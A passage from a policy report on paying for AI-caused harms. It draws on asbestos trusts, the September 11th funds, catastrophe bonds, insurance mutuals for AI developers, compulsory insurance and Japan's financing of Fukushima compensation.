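The total was larger with the settlement because the trust would spend less on lawyers and expected to sell its Manville stock at a better price. It expected a better price partly because buyers could be sure that the company would face no more asbestos claims. The judges suspected that the assumed stock prices made the settlement look better than it was. But even with the same price of $10 a share in both cases, claimants as a group would have received about $1.4 billion more with the settlement. Sharing the loss can therefore increase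 the total paid to claimants, provided it also ends the lawsuits.

The trust expected to raise the payment to 13.6 percent in 1998 and send the difference to everyone it had already paid, but it had to cut the payment instead. *Testimony of Mark Lederer* (Lederer, 2005), by the trust's chief financial officer, gives the percentages up to 2005, and Drugwatch gives the one for 2025.

| Period | Payment percentage | A $40,000 claim receives |
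|---|---|---|
| November 1988 to mid-1990 | 100 | $40,000 |
| Mid-1990 to 1995 | Payments stopped, except for hardship | Usually nothing |
| 1994, for claims settled or won before November 1990 | About 70 | $28,000 |
| 1995 to 2000 | 10 | $4,000 |
| From June 2001 | 5 | $2,000 |
| 2025 | 5.1 | $2,040 |

People with equally serious illnesses therefore received very different amounts, depending mainly on when the trust paid them. *Sorting Bugs and Features of Mass Tort Bankruptcy* criticizes this pattern, in which some people get less for a serious illness that appears late than others got for a milder one that appeared early. The 10 percent rate was fairer than full payment but still too generous to the people paid before 2001. The settlement's rules didn't let the trust ask for any of that money back.

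In 2002 the trust shifted money toward the most serious disease. It raised the value of a claim for mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, from $200,000 to $350,000. For lung cancer without other signs of asbestos disease, it replaced a fixed value of $60,000 with individual review and an average value of $40,000. The trust paid 5 percent of a claim's value, so a mesothelioma payment rose from $10,000 to $17,500, while the average payment for these lung cancer claims fell from $3,000 to $2,000. Claimants could use the older rules until October 2003, and filings jumped that year, probably because lawyers hurried to meet the deadline.

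The Manville asbestos trust is still paying claims and has paid more than $5 billion to over a million people, according to *Johns Manville & Asbestos*, a page by Motley Rice, a law firm that represents claimants. In 2024 it settled 13,572 claims for about $3,650 each. The trust has survived its bad start by paying only about 5 percent of each claim.

Other asbestos trusts also pay only a fraction of each claim, from about 4 percent at Owens Corning Fibreboard to 60 percent at DII Industries in Drugwatch's 2025 list. The percentage can rise or fall as forecasts change. Celotex Asbestos Settlement Trust's *Notice of Payment Percentage and DCP Adjustments* (2023) cut the trust's rate from 8 to 7 percent. Under its earlier *Notice of Payment Percentage Change* (2015), people who choose individual review get whatever percentage is in force on the day of payment. A claimant who expects a cut therefore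 still has a reason to hurry, and one whose claim waits a year for review may lose money through no fault of their own.

### Why nobody could count the claimants

Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, so a forecaster has to estimate the total number of claims from the few people who are already ill. Suppose 10,000 people have fallen ill when a trust opens. If they are a tenth of everyone who eventually will, the trust faces 100,000 claims, but if they are a fiftieth, it faces 500,000, and the early cases look the same either way. A wrong estimate of a typical claim's value is easier to correct, because the trust can learn the actual value from a few thousand settlements within a year or so.

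Lederer's testimony lists the forecasts for Manville:

| Year of forecast | Claims covered | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1982 to 2009 | 45,000 | 30,000 to 120,000 |
| 1986 | Life of the trust | None given | 83,000 to 100,000 |
| 1993 | Future claims to 2049 | 302,000 | None given |
| 1997 | Future claims | 550,000 | None given |
| 2001 | 2001 to 2049 | 1,422,000 | 748,000 to 2,685,000 |
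| 2005 | 2005 to 2054 | 900,000 | 600,000 to 1,500,000 |

By September 2005 the trust had already received more than 690,000 claims.

Forecasters did better with cancer than with other illnesses, because its frequency depends on how much asbestos people breathed. Actual cancer claims were 77 percent above the 1993 forecast but only 8 percent below the 2001 forecast. Claims for other illnesses were 163 percent above the first forecast and 22 percent below the second. Many of these claimants had marks on an X-ray but no disability, so their number depended on how many workers lawyers had screened and what evidence the trust accepted. Filings dropped when the trust began auditing X-rays and rose again when it settled a lawsuit over the audits in 1999.

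The trust's rules thus changed the number it was trying to predict. Better medical data would not have solved this problem. The epidemiologist behind the 1983 forecast had warned that there could be over 600,000 claims if people with minimal X-ray changes filed in large numbers. They did, and 573,000 non-cancer claims arrived, but the central estimate had not reflected the warning.

### The September 11th fund's cuts in 2019

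Congress reopened the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) in 2011 for people made ill by dust and fumes from the attacks, and by 2015 Congress had given it $7.375 billion. The fund's administrators didn't know how many people had breathed the dust, and many of the cancers take years to develop. In February 2018 they expected to spend a total of $7.295 billion, but a year later they expected to spend $11.991 billion, according to *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya Testifies*.

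The fund made its shortfall worse by trying to be open about it. In October 2018 it asked the public how to share the remaining money and said that people who filed before any cut was announced would be exempt. The fund had been getting about 700 claims a month. VCF's *Determination of Funding Insufficiency* (2019) reports that it got more than 8,100 over the next four months, and it could no longer keep its promise. It cut awards by 50 percent for claims filed by 1 February 2019 and by 70 percent for later ones. Some of the rush was useful, since people who needed help came forward and the forecast improved. Manville's 2001 cut gave claimants less reason to rush because it applied retroactively to claims filed since about October 2000.

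Bhattacharyya, who ran the fund, had considered paying full awards until the money ran out, but that would have left nothing for seriously ill people who hadn't yet filed. Cutting only the largest awards would have hurt people too sick to work. Most commenters preferred a percentage cut for everyone.

The cut reduced awards by more than the stated percentage for claimants with other compensation, because the law made the fund subtract that compensation in full. In one of the fund's examples, a claimant has a $90,000 loss and a $35,000 lawsuit settlement, so the normal award is $55,000. Halving the loss to $45,000 before subtracting the settlement leaves $10,000, 82 percent less than the normal award. With a 70 percent cut, the claimant would get nothing. A fund can avoid this by subtracting other compensation before applying the percentage cut.

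The cuts lasted about five months. In July 2019 Congress promised whatever money the fund needed for claims filed until October 2090, and the fund restored the reduced awards, according to the Justice Department's *September 11th Victim Compensation Fund to End Award Reductions*. By the end of May 2026 the fund had awarded $18.02 billion (VCF, 2026), nearly two and a half times its old limit.

### Part payment of terrorism judgments

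Congress created the US Victims of State Sponsored Terrorism Fund in 2015 to pay people who hold US court judgments against countries that sponsor terrorism, along with some people whose awards Congress set by law. The fund's income is irregular because most of it comes from federal enforcement cases. The judgments are often for millions of dollars each.

In January 2026 the Justice Department announced the fund's largest round, $2.825 billion for nearly 22,000 people, bringing the total since the fund began to over $10 billion. The average payment is about $128,000, which is less than 3 percent of a $5 million claim. More than 1,300 people had joined since the previous round.

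The fund originally paid all claimants the same percentage of their claims. Under the U.S. Code, half the money now goes to September 11th victims and half to everyone else. Each half is divided pro rata, so a new claimant reduces payments only to others in the same group. The two groups receive the same percentage only if their total claims are equal. If $1 billion were available and one group held $50 billion of claims and the other $10 billion, the first would get 1 percent and the second 5 percent. Edgeworth Economics' *An Empirical Analysis of Payments to Victims of the September 11th Attacks* (2026), which three September 11th widows commissioned, found that September 11th claimants have received substantially smaller percentages since the change.

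Congress has also used top-ups to help people who joined late. GAO calculated that 2,081 victims of the 1983 Beirut barracks and 1996 Khobar Towers bombings needed about $614 million to reach the percentage that other victims outside the September 11th group had already received.

### What an AI fund should settle in advance

An AI fund may also run short of money for claimants within weeks of a disaster, because one faulty model could injure thousands of people. The law creating the fund should set the rule for sharing money before anyone knows whether it will favor them.

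The fund should hold back part of each payment at first, and set the initial percentage of each claim it pays using a high estimate of total claims rather than its best estimate. Suppose it has $1 billion after a model failure. Its best estimate is $500 million in bodily injury claims and $1.5 billion in financial loss claims, but each figure could be twice as high. The law requires the fund to pay bodily injury claims at twice the percentage it pays on financial loss claims.

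| | Bodily injury | Financial loss | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment, based on the high estimate | 40 percent | 20 percent | $500 million, if the best estimate is right |
| Top-up, if the best estimate is right | 40 percent | 20 percent | $500 million |
| Final share | 80 percent | 40 percent | $1 billion |

If claims reach the high estimate instead, the first payment uses up the whole $1 billion, and early and late claimants still get the same percentages.

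Paying bodily injury claims first is defensible because an injured person may need treatment at once, while a business can often insure its data or absorb a loss. But the distinction is crude, since someone who loses their life savings when an AI agent transfers them to a thief may be worse off than someone with a minor burn. The fund could make early payments for hardship, as Manville did during its freeze. The September 11th fund could pay terminally ill claimants in as little as three weeks.

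The top-up rule should set review dates and say who decides on changes. Manville's settlement required a review at least every three years, and the trustees could change the payment percentage only with the consent of representatives of both present and future claimants. An AI fund could review its percentages every six months after a disaster and automatically top up earlier claimants to any higher percentage. A cut should apply to all unpaid claims, whatever their filing date, so that warning of a cut doesn't start a rush to file.

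For harms that show up quickly, such as emptied bank accounts, a filing deadline two years after the event would let the fund count its claims and pay out the rest of the money. If an AI system caused injuries that took decades to appear, the fund would have to keep money back for people who don't yet know they are ill.

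## Buying reinsurance, forming a mutual and issuing catastrophe bonds

A fund is less likely to have to cut payments if somebody else has agreed to bear part of a large loss. Reinsurers and bond investors will do this for a price. A mutual insurer, which belongs to the companies it insures, spreads the loss among them instead.

### How excess-of-loss reinsurance works

In an excess-of-loss contract, the reinsurer pays the part of a loss above a threshold called the attachment point, up to a limit. The battery fund's contract had an attachment point of $100 million and a limit of $150 million. If a faulty batch had caused $180 million of claims, the reinsurer would have paid $80 million. It would have paid nothing if the claims had been $90 million. The fund owed the premium every year, whatever its claims.

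A reinsurer sets the premium by estimating its average payment and adding an amount for expenses, profit and the chance that the estimate is wrong. Suppose an AI fund wants the same layer and expects one accident a year that costs at least $10 million. Under the Pareto formula, the reinsurer would pay an average of about $2 million a year if the tail index is 1.5, $9 million if it is 1, and $21 million if it is 0.7. A reinsurer that can't tell which index is right will probably charge for the heavy tail or decline to sell.

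Most reinsurance contracts last a year, so reinsurers can raise their prices or withdraw just after a disaster, as insurers did with terrorism cover after 11 September 2001. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts insurers' losses from the attacks at $32.5 billion. A fund that relies on annual contracts could survive one catastrophe and then have no reinsurance for the next.

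### A $500 million catastrophe bond from sale to payout

A catastrophe bond fixes the price of protection for several years, often three, and investors put up all the money in advance. Suppose an AI fund wants $500 million of protection. It sets up a separate company (a special purpose vehicle), which sells $500 million of bonds to hedge funds and other specialist investors. The vehicle puts their money in safe assets such as government bonds. Each year the fund pays the vehicle a premium, which the vehicle passes on to the investors along with the interest on the safe assets.

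If no defined disaster happens within three years, the investors get their $500 million back. If one does, the vehicle gives the fund some or all of the money, and the investors lose that amount. The payment doesn't depend on whether the investors can pay at that point, because the vehicle already holds their cash.

Suppose a $500 million bond has a 2 percent chance each year of a total loss, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. If investors ask for four times that, the fund pays $40 million a year, or 8 percent of the sum protected. Over three years without a disaster, it would pay $120 million and receive nothing. If a disaster came at the end of the second year, it would have paid $80 million and would receive $500 million.

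The fund could save the $40 million a year instead. At 4 percent interest, it would accumulate $500 million in a little over ten years, but the disaster has an 18 percent chance of happening within the first ten. A bond is therefore most useful to a new fund, which has no reserve yet. An older fund with a large reserve might do better to save the premium.

### Prices and triggers in today's bond market

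A multiple of four is normal for a catastrophe bond. Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts past multiples at roughly two to five, with the higher ones for new or poorly understood risks. *As cat bond loss multiples tighten* (Artemis, 2026) reports that the rating agency AM Best found multiples kept shrinking in the first half of 2026. At a multiple of two, the bond in the example would cost only $20 million a year, but investors are unlikely to price AI risk as low as a well-studied hurricane risk.

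The catastrophe bond market is also small compared with the largest AI losses. Evans (2026), in *Cat bond issuance hits $20bn at fastest pace in 2026*, reports that the total value of outstanding bonds passed $66 billion for the first time in November. A $50 billion loss from a model failure would use up about three-quarters of that. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) lists a record 48 deals in the second quarter, with an average size of $236 million. The largest raised $1.5 billion for the insurer State Farm. Most of the deals cover storms and earthquakes, and none is listed as covering AI.

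The trigger is the rule that determines whether investors lose their money. An indemnity trigger is based on the losses of the insurer or fund that sponsored the bond, an industry index trigger on the losses of all insurers together, and a parametric trigger on a physical measurement, such as wind speed. By value, 81 percent of the second quarter's bonds had indemnity triggers, 15 percent used an industry index and about 3 percent were parametric.

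A parametric bond can pay within weeks because nobody has to add up claims, but it may not pay after a damaging event. Hurricane Beryl struck Jamaica in July 2024, and the country's $150 million bond paid nothing because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough. Insurers use the term "basis risk" for this mismatch between payout and loss. Hurricane Melissa met the bond's conditions in October 2025, and Jamaica received the full sum. Jamaica evidently thought the risk worth taking, since it sold a new $200 million bond in May 2026.

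A catastrophe bond for AI harms might pay if a major model went offline for 72 hours, but it would then pay nothing if the model stayed online and gave thousands of patients dangerous advice. An indemnity trigger, which bases payment on the compensation fund's approved claims, would avoid this problem. Investors would probably insist on an independent audit of the fund's decisions, because they would worry that it might relax its eligibility rules once their money was paying the claims. The bond could also mature before slow injuries had produced any claims.

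### COVAX and Pool Re

In 2021 the World Health Organization opened a no-fault scheme for COVAX, the program that supplied COVID-19 vaccines to poorer countries. It covered 92 economies and offered a lump sum to people who suffered a serious, lasting injury and to the families of those who died. Anyone who accepted the money gave up further claims. Donors financed the scheme through a small levy on each dose, and the insurer Chubb helped arrange private insurance to back it.

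Combining a levy with insurance suits a new fund because a levy per dose raises little money at first. A levy of 10 cents would have raised only $10 million from the first 100 million doses, and one early cluster of injuries could have cost more than that. The insurers had some evidence for estimating the risk, since trials had tested the vaccines on tens of thousands of people and doctors had decades of experience with other vaccines. An AI fund could give insurers much less evidence. It should also choose its claims officers independently of its insurers. ESIS, the firm that handled COVAX claims, is a Chubb subsidiary, and an insurer saves money when claims officers refuse claims.

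A scheme that covers deliberate harm can pass part of its risk to private reinsurers, as Pool Re does in Britain. British insurers and the government created Pool Re in 1993, after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to withdraw terrorism cover. It is a mutual that reinsures its members against terrorist damage to commercial property, and the Treasury backs it. Pool Re has built up its own reserve and buys more than £2 billion of private reinsurance.

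In 2019 Pool Re also sponsored the first catastrophe bond devoted to terrorism, for £75 million, and in 2022 it sponsored another for £100 million. Investors will evidently accept a man-made risk that nobody can forecast well. But Pool Re had existed for 26 years before it sold the first bond, and even the second was worth less than 5 percent of its reinsurance. Catastrophe bonds likewise supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber cover, as Trout and colleagues note, partly because investors charge a lot for locking up the full sum.

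### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most insurance for AI losses is unintended, which insurers call silent coverage. If a clinic's liability policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer could have to pay when the clinic's chatbot injures a patient, even though it never charged for that risk. Trout and colleagues think underwriters underestimate silent coverage. In one survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters believed their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one in five businesses had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

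Insurers have begun to remove cover for harms caused by AI. In late 2025, several large American insurers, including AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, asked regulators to let them exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026, the data company Verisk introduced standard exclusions for generative AI that insurers can add to general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* warns that businesses will hesitate to use a technology they can't insure.

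These exclusions would also cost a compensation fund money. If the clinic's policy excludes AI, the fund pays the patient and can then recover only what the clinic itself can afford. A fund that budgets for recoveries should check which exclusions the responsible companies' insurers have adopted.

New companies are trying to fill the gap. Trout lists Armilla AI, Testudo, Vouch and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which help insurers price AI risks or provide cover for those risks. According to Fortune (2025), the kind of policy AIUC has in mind might pay out if an AI sales agent exposed customers' personal data or an AI assistant misquoted tax rules. A business that passed AIUC's audit could get better terms, much as a driver pays less to insure a car with airbags.

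Trout and colleagues forecast that large businesses could buy billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. They also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a failure at the company that supplied the model. That is sensible for an insurer, which could otherwise owe money to thousands of customers at once, but the new policies would then leave out the correlated losses that most threaten a compensation fund.

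Companies that train AI models have trouble buying insurance too. Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can't get enough cover even for their current lawsuits, which involve much smaller harms than a catastrophe would.

### Which conditions of insurability AI losses fail

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists five standard conditions that make a risk easier to insure. Everyday AI errors meet most of these conditions reasonably well, but a catastrophe meets almost none of them.

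| Condition | Everyday AI errors | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Many similar and independent risks | Thousands of businesses, though many use the same model | A handful of developers |
| Losses are accidental | Usually | Not if a criminal or a government misuses the model |
| Clear time, place, cause and amount | Often, if the business keeps logs | Often disputed for years |
| Insurers can calculate the chance of loss | Roughly, from tests and early claims | No |
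| Affordable premiums | Probably | Only for the largest developers |

Deliberate misuse is a particular problem because insurance can encourage it. Some researchers have found that ransomware insurance made ransomware more profitable, since criminals knew insured victims could pay. A fund that compensated businesses for AI-assisted extortion could make that extortion more profitable too.

Insurers told Trout that a few of them might cover a frontier developer's catastrophic risks up to a few hundred million dollars, for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. Cyber policies typically cost 0.05 to 0.5 percent of the limit. At these rates, a developer would pay $18 million to $30 million a year for $300 million of catastrophe cover, but typically no more than $1.5 million for the same amount of cyber cover. Trout expects that nobody would sell catastrophe cover much above $500 million.

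A risk that fails these conditions can still be insurable, because insurers differ in how much uncertainty they will accept. Trout's best example is nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time estimated one per 20,000. But AI models change much faster than reactors.

### Layers of cover for an AI catastrophe

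People with an interest in AI insurance have written much of the case for it. Trout works for AIUC, whose founders include Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist, as the three disclose in their joint essay, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Trout did the research for the 2025 article before joining AIUC, which did not pay for it. Still, AIUC audits AI systems for insurers, so it would probably gain customers if the law made developers buy insurance.

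In July 2026 Trout and colleagues, who include staff of several insurers, outlined a way to cover losses from AI catastrophes in layers. Insurers and reinsurers would supply some, but not most, of the money. A mutual owned by the frontier developers would supply more, and catastrophe bonds would raise money from outside investors. Special liability rules could include shared liability of the kind Friedman proposes. The government would cover losses above the private layers.

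The sketch gives no dollar amounts for the layers, so readers can't tell whether they would be enough. In the glossary, Trout and colleagues give a rough upper limit for conventional private insurance, treating losses above $50 billion as nearly uninsurable.

The layers also need a common trigger. Suppose the mutual pays when a court finds a developer liable, the bond pays when a model has been offline for three days, and the government pays when it declares a disaster. A flaw that caused $5 billion of injuries without an outage might exhaust the mutual's money without triggering payment from the bond or the government. The simplest remedy is for every layer to use the same definition of an event and the same loss total, such as the sum of claims the compensation fund has approved.

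Developers know more about their models than any insurer does, and Trout and colleagues suggest a useful way to narrow that gap. Governments test some frontier models in secret for their ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they could give insurers summary scores from those tests, which no private company could produce. A score wouldn't reveal how to misuse the model, but it could show an insurer that one developer's safeguards were much weaker than another's.

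### A mutual owned by frontier developers

A mutual is meant to prevent disasters as well as pay for them. Its members own it, so they benefit directly when it finds a cheap way to reduce losses, whereas companies that pay a flat levy gain little by being careful. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) proposes a mutual that would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pool its members' safety research.

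Suppose five developers each buy a $2 billion policy from their mutual and pay an annual premium of 8 percent of the limit. The mutual collects $800 million a year, so it needs two and a half years to collect enough to pay one full claim. Until then, the members have to put in capital or the mutual has to buy reinsurance. If one security flaw affected three of the five developers, the mutual could owe $6 billion.

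Members get cheaper cover than they would from outside insurers because a mutual can return money it doesn't need. If each developer has a 1 percent chance per year of a full claim, expected claims are $100 million a year, and the mutual could eventually return most of the $800 million to members or add it to its capital. But the mutual only spreads losses within the AI industry, so bringing in outside money would require reinsurance or bonds.

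As with retrospective premiums, a compensation fund should rely more on money the mutual already holds than on money it can demand from its members later.

A mutual would normally pay once a member's liability was established, which could take years. The nuclear industry's mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, avoids much of this difficulty because it covers its members' own property and lost output. Payments to the public come from American Nuclear Insurers and the retrospective premiums. Shipowners' mutuals do cover harm to others, but they can be slow to pay. One of them, the London P&I Club, was still contesting the *Prestige* claims in 2023.

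Members of a mutual want low losses, and they can get them by preventing accidents or by resisting claims. Victims would be better protected if the compensation fund decided the awards and the mutual had to reimburse it within a fixed time.

A mutual's greatest advantage over an ordinary insurer is its access to information that developers keep hidden. Developers employ most of the people who understand frontier models, and Trout suggests lending some of them to the mutual, as nuclear operators have done with their engineers. The mutual could also inspect models that a developer would never show to an ordinary insurer. Developers might still hold back their most valuable secrets if they feared a competitor's employee would see them, so the inspectors would need strict confidentiality rules.

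Many large American law firms insure one another through mutuals even though they compete fiercely (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). This weakens the objection that AI companies are too competitive to cooperate. The comparison is limited, though, because a single firm's malpractice rarely threatens the whole legal profession.

The mutual's own staff could require safeguards as a condition of cover and raise the premium of a developer that ignored a warning. If insurance were compulsory, the mutual could shut a developer down by refusing cover, but it might hesitate to threaten one of its five owners with that. Trout notes that the US McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law but doesn't protect boycotts, so the members also couldn't arbitrarily keep out a competitor.

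### What compulsory insurance should require

Developers may not form a mutual voluntarily, since each would prefer the others to pay for safety research. Several writers therefore want the law to require insurance. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* compares insurers with independent auditors whom developers would choose and pay. The auditor loses nothing directly if a model it approved causes harm, but the insurer has to pay, which is why car insurers finance crash tests.

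Trout thinks the wrong kind of requirement would achieve little and contrasts two versions.

| | Broad, shallow requirement | Narrow, deep requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Named catastrophes |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Barred |
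| Pure captives | Allowed | Barred |
| Likely insurer | Competing specialists and captives | A mutual or a compulsory pool |

A pure captive is a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. Trout gives three reasons for barring pure captives from covering AI catastrophes. A captive is too dependent on its parent to restrain it. It does nothing to finance safety research that would help the whole industry. It also gives the richest companies an easy way to comply, while smaller developers have to buy expensive cover or leave the market.

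Captives also protect victims poorly, because the premium stays within the corporate group. But they can buy reinsurance, which brings in outside money and an independent assessment of the risk. A law could accept a captive that had reinsured, say, 90 percent of its exposure with financially strong, independent companies. Few captives could find that much reinsurance for limits of $2 billion, so the exception would matter only if the market grew.

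If developers don't form a mutual, Trout proposes that the government require insurers to cover them together through a joint underwriting association. Premiums would be higher than in a mutual, and the insurers would probably do less to prevent losses. The possibility of such a pool should encourage developers to form a mutual themselves.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in ways that make developers safer, because insurers have struggled to do this for cybersecurity. Trout replies that insurers can still require specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). Even a crude premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations would give the company a reason to expand more cautiously.

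Both sides recognize that reducing liability is different from reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This made the company harder to sue, but it also learned less about how to prevent the next attack. Trout proposes liability without fault, which would make such evidence matter less. A no-fault fund that billed insurers for its awards would help for the same reason, although insurers would still have a reason to dispute causation.

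Trout designed the narrow requirement to prevent catastrophes, so it would not help someone who loses $20,000 to a faulty AI agent. A compensation fund would still need a levy to pay ordinary claims.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI developers

Reti and Weil propose that developers sponsor catastrophe bonds themselves. They assume an expected loss of 2 percent a year and a multiple of four to six. Their formula multiplies the two and then adds the expected loss again, which gives a yearly cost of 10 to 14 percent. By the usual measure, that is five to seven times the expected loss, above the historical range.

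Under one proposal, five developers might each pay $10 million a year, and the combined $50 million would support catastrophe bonds worth $350 million to $500 million. If the chance of a total loss is 2 percent a year, as estimated, the developers would get back an average of $7 million to $10 million a year. But the estimate is a guess. If the true chance were 0.2 percent, the developers would be paying 50 to 70 times the expected loss. If it were 10 percent, investors would make little or no profit.

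The essay forecasts that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. At the same prices, $5 billion of bonds would cost developers $500 million to $700 million a year. Growth would also depend on finding investors willing to lose money when AI companies do. Hurricane bonds attract investors because a storm in Florida rarely moves the stock market. An AI disaster probably would. Trout and colleagues cite a figure that AI-related companies have accounted for roughly three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 index of large American companies since ChatGPT's release. Many pension funds would therefore lose money on their shares and their catastrophe bonds at the same time.

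Reti and Weil see an opportunity here because a hedge fund could collect interest on catastrophe bonds while betting against technology shares. That could work for a few specialists, but the cost of the bets would reduce their overall return, so they would want a higher return from the bonds.

The essay considers court awards, measurable events and total losses across the industry as triggers for payment. A court award identifies who was responsible but arrives slowly. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, allows quick payment but may not match the harm. As a compromise, the essay proposes moving the money into escrow when the event occurs and releasing it after a court confirms liability. This secures the money, but victims still have to wait for the court. A no-fault fund could ask for a first payment when the event occurs and the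 rest based on the claims it approves.

To deal with hidden information, Reti and Weil propose a Catastrophic Risk Index, in which independent assessors would score each developer's safety practices. Safer developers would pay less for their bonds. Investors would need audits and public data to trust the scores, and providing these would make the industry more open. Trout and colleagues answer that investors can't discover a price by trading unless someone has first assessed the models, which is expensive. The index would require those assessments, so the two positions are closer than they look.

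The index would have little influence at the starting size. If each developer had $100 million of cover, the lowest and highest prices would differ by $4 million a year. Reti and Weil write that frontier developers spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. A $4 million saving wouldn't persuade a developer to delay a profitable model, although a bad public score might embarrass the developer. Bondholders also have no right to inspect a laboratory or stop a release, so they could police developers only by refusing to buy the bonds.

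The essay treats investors' refusal to buy a catastrophe bond as informative, because it might mean that the risk is higher than developers have assumed. It might equally mean that investors found the trigger confusing or already owned too many AI shares. Regulators would have reason to investigate a failed sale, but they couldn't infer the probability of harm from it.

Even together, these private sources would cover only a small part of the losses from a major disaster. If a developer had $500 million of conventional insurance, a $2 billion policy from a mutual and the whole $500 million bond, they would pay $3 billion after a $50 billion model failure, or 6 percent of the loss.

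## Borrowing and government guarantees

Victims would bear the other $47 billion unless the government paid. A government can help in four ways, which differ mainly in who bears the final loss. Suppose the compensation fund is empty when an AI disaster that had a 1 percent chance of happening each year causes $10 billion of approved claims.

| Arrangement | What the industry pays | Who bears the final loss |
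|---|---|---|
| Loan at 4 percent over 20 years | About $740 million a year after the disaster | The industry and its future customers, or taxpayers if the industry shrinks |
| Guarantee sold for a fee | $100 million a year before the disaster | Taxpayers, less the fees collected |
| Shared payment (insurers pay the first $2 billion and 20 percent of the rest) | $3.6 billion | Insurers, and taxpayers for $6.4 billion |
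| Unplanned rescue | Whatever politicians decide afterward | Nobody knows in advance |

The fee in the second row equals the expected loss, so it is fair on average. But if the disaster came after five years, the state would have collected $500 million and owe $10 billion. A loan looks cheaper for taxpayers, but repayment depends on the levy, as the Treasury's advances to the black lung fund show. Real arrangements often mix these types. For example, Japan's response to the Fukushima disaster began as a rescue and became something close to a loan.

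### How Japan pays for Fukushima

Japanese law puts no limit on what a nuclear operator owes after an accident. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, which was run by Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The Electricity Forum's *TEPCO faces $25 billion in liabilities* reports that the chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, ruled out both a ceiling on the company's liability and an exemption.

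The law required far less financial security than that. The main source for the figures is NDF and TEPCO's *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), the fifth in a series of rescue plans that TEPCO has drawn up with its state lender. It sets security of ¥191 billion against an estimated compensation bill of ¥13.67 trillion, about 71 times as much. TEPCO has raised its estimate of the bill 23 times:

| Date of estimate | Expected compensation |
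|---|---|
| October 2011 | ¥1.0 trillion |
| December 2013 | ¥4.9 trillion |
| June 2017 | ¥9.7 trillion |
| September 2019 | ¥11.4 trillion |
| January 2026 | ¥13.7 trillion |

Japan had no plan for covering the difference, so it created a state-backed facility in 2011, now called the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation (NDF). The government gives the NDF special bonds, which the NDF cashes when TEPCO needs money. The government borrows to provide the cash, the NDF passes it to TEPCO, and TEPCO pays the claimants.

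TEPCO asks the NDF for money about once a month. According to TEPCO's *Financial Assistance from the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation* (2026), it received ¥4.8 billion on 24 August 2026 from its 172nd request. By then it had received ¥11.56 trillion from the NDF and ¥189 billion under its indemnity contract, a total of about $78 billion at ¥150 to the dollar. The indemnity supplied only 1.6 percent of that total. TEPCO announced another payment from the NDF on 25 November. The government has capped the bonds that fund the NDF's payments at ¥15.4 trillion. Besides compensating people and businesses, the bonds also pay for cleaning up contaminated land and storing the soil.

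### Who repays the money

The NDF's payments are legally grants, so TEPCO doesn't record them as debt. The government is supposed to recover the money in three ways.

All of Japan's nuclear operators pay a general contribution. The Asia Business Daily's *TEPCO "Operating at a Loss, Unable to Pay Fukushima Compensation This Year"* put the total at ¥194.6 billion in 2023, and TEPCO's share has recently been ¥67.6 billion. TEPCO alone also owes a special contribution, but only when it makes a profit. The NDF holds more than half of TEPCO's votes and is supposed to sell its shares at a gain of ¥4 trillion, which would pay for the cleanup of contaminated land.

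Electricity customers bear much of the cost. The Asahi Shimbun's *The hidden costs households must pay for nuclear disaster in 2011* found that TEPCO and six other utilities were to cover ¥5.5 trillion of an earlier ¥7.9 trillion estimate through general contributions, which they add to household bills. The official reason for charging the other utilities was to build a reserve for future accidents, but the money is going toward the 2011 disaster.

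People who had switched to suppliers without nuclear plants would have escaped this charge. The government therefore added about ¥60 billion a year to the fees for using the grid, for 40 years, according to CNIC, a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. Today's customers are thus paying money that the government argued utilities should have been collecting from earlier customers since 1966, when commercial nuclear power began.

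Taxpayers cover the interest on the government's borrowing. An older estimate in *Study: Interest on TEPCO loans to cost taxpayers 218 billion yen* assumed that the NDF would need 19 to 34 years to sell its TEPCO shares.

### Whether this is solvency or a long public loan

TEPCO could not have paid the victims by itself. In January it forecast net assets of about ¥1.5 trillion for the end of March 2026. Japan's Board of Audit found in 2022 that the government had not yet recovered about ¥8 trillion of the support, according to RNA News (2022). If TEPCO had recorded even a quarter of that as debt, it would have been insolvent.

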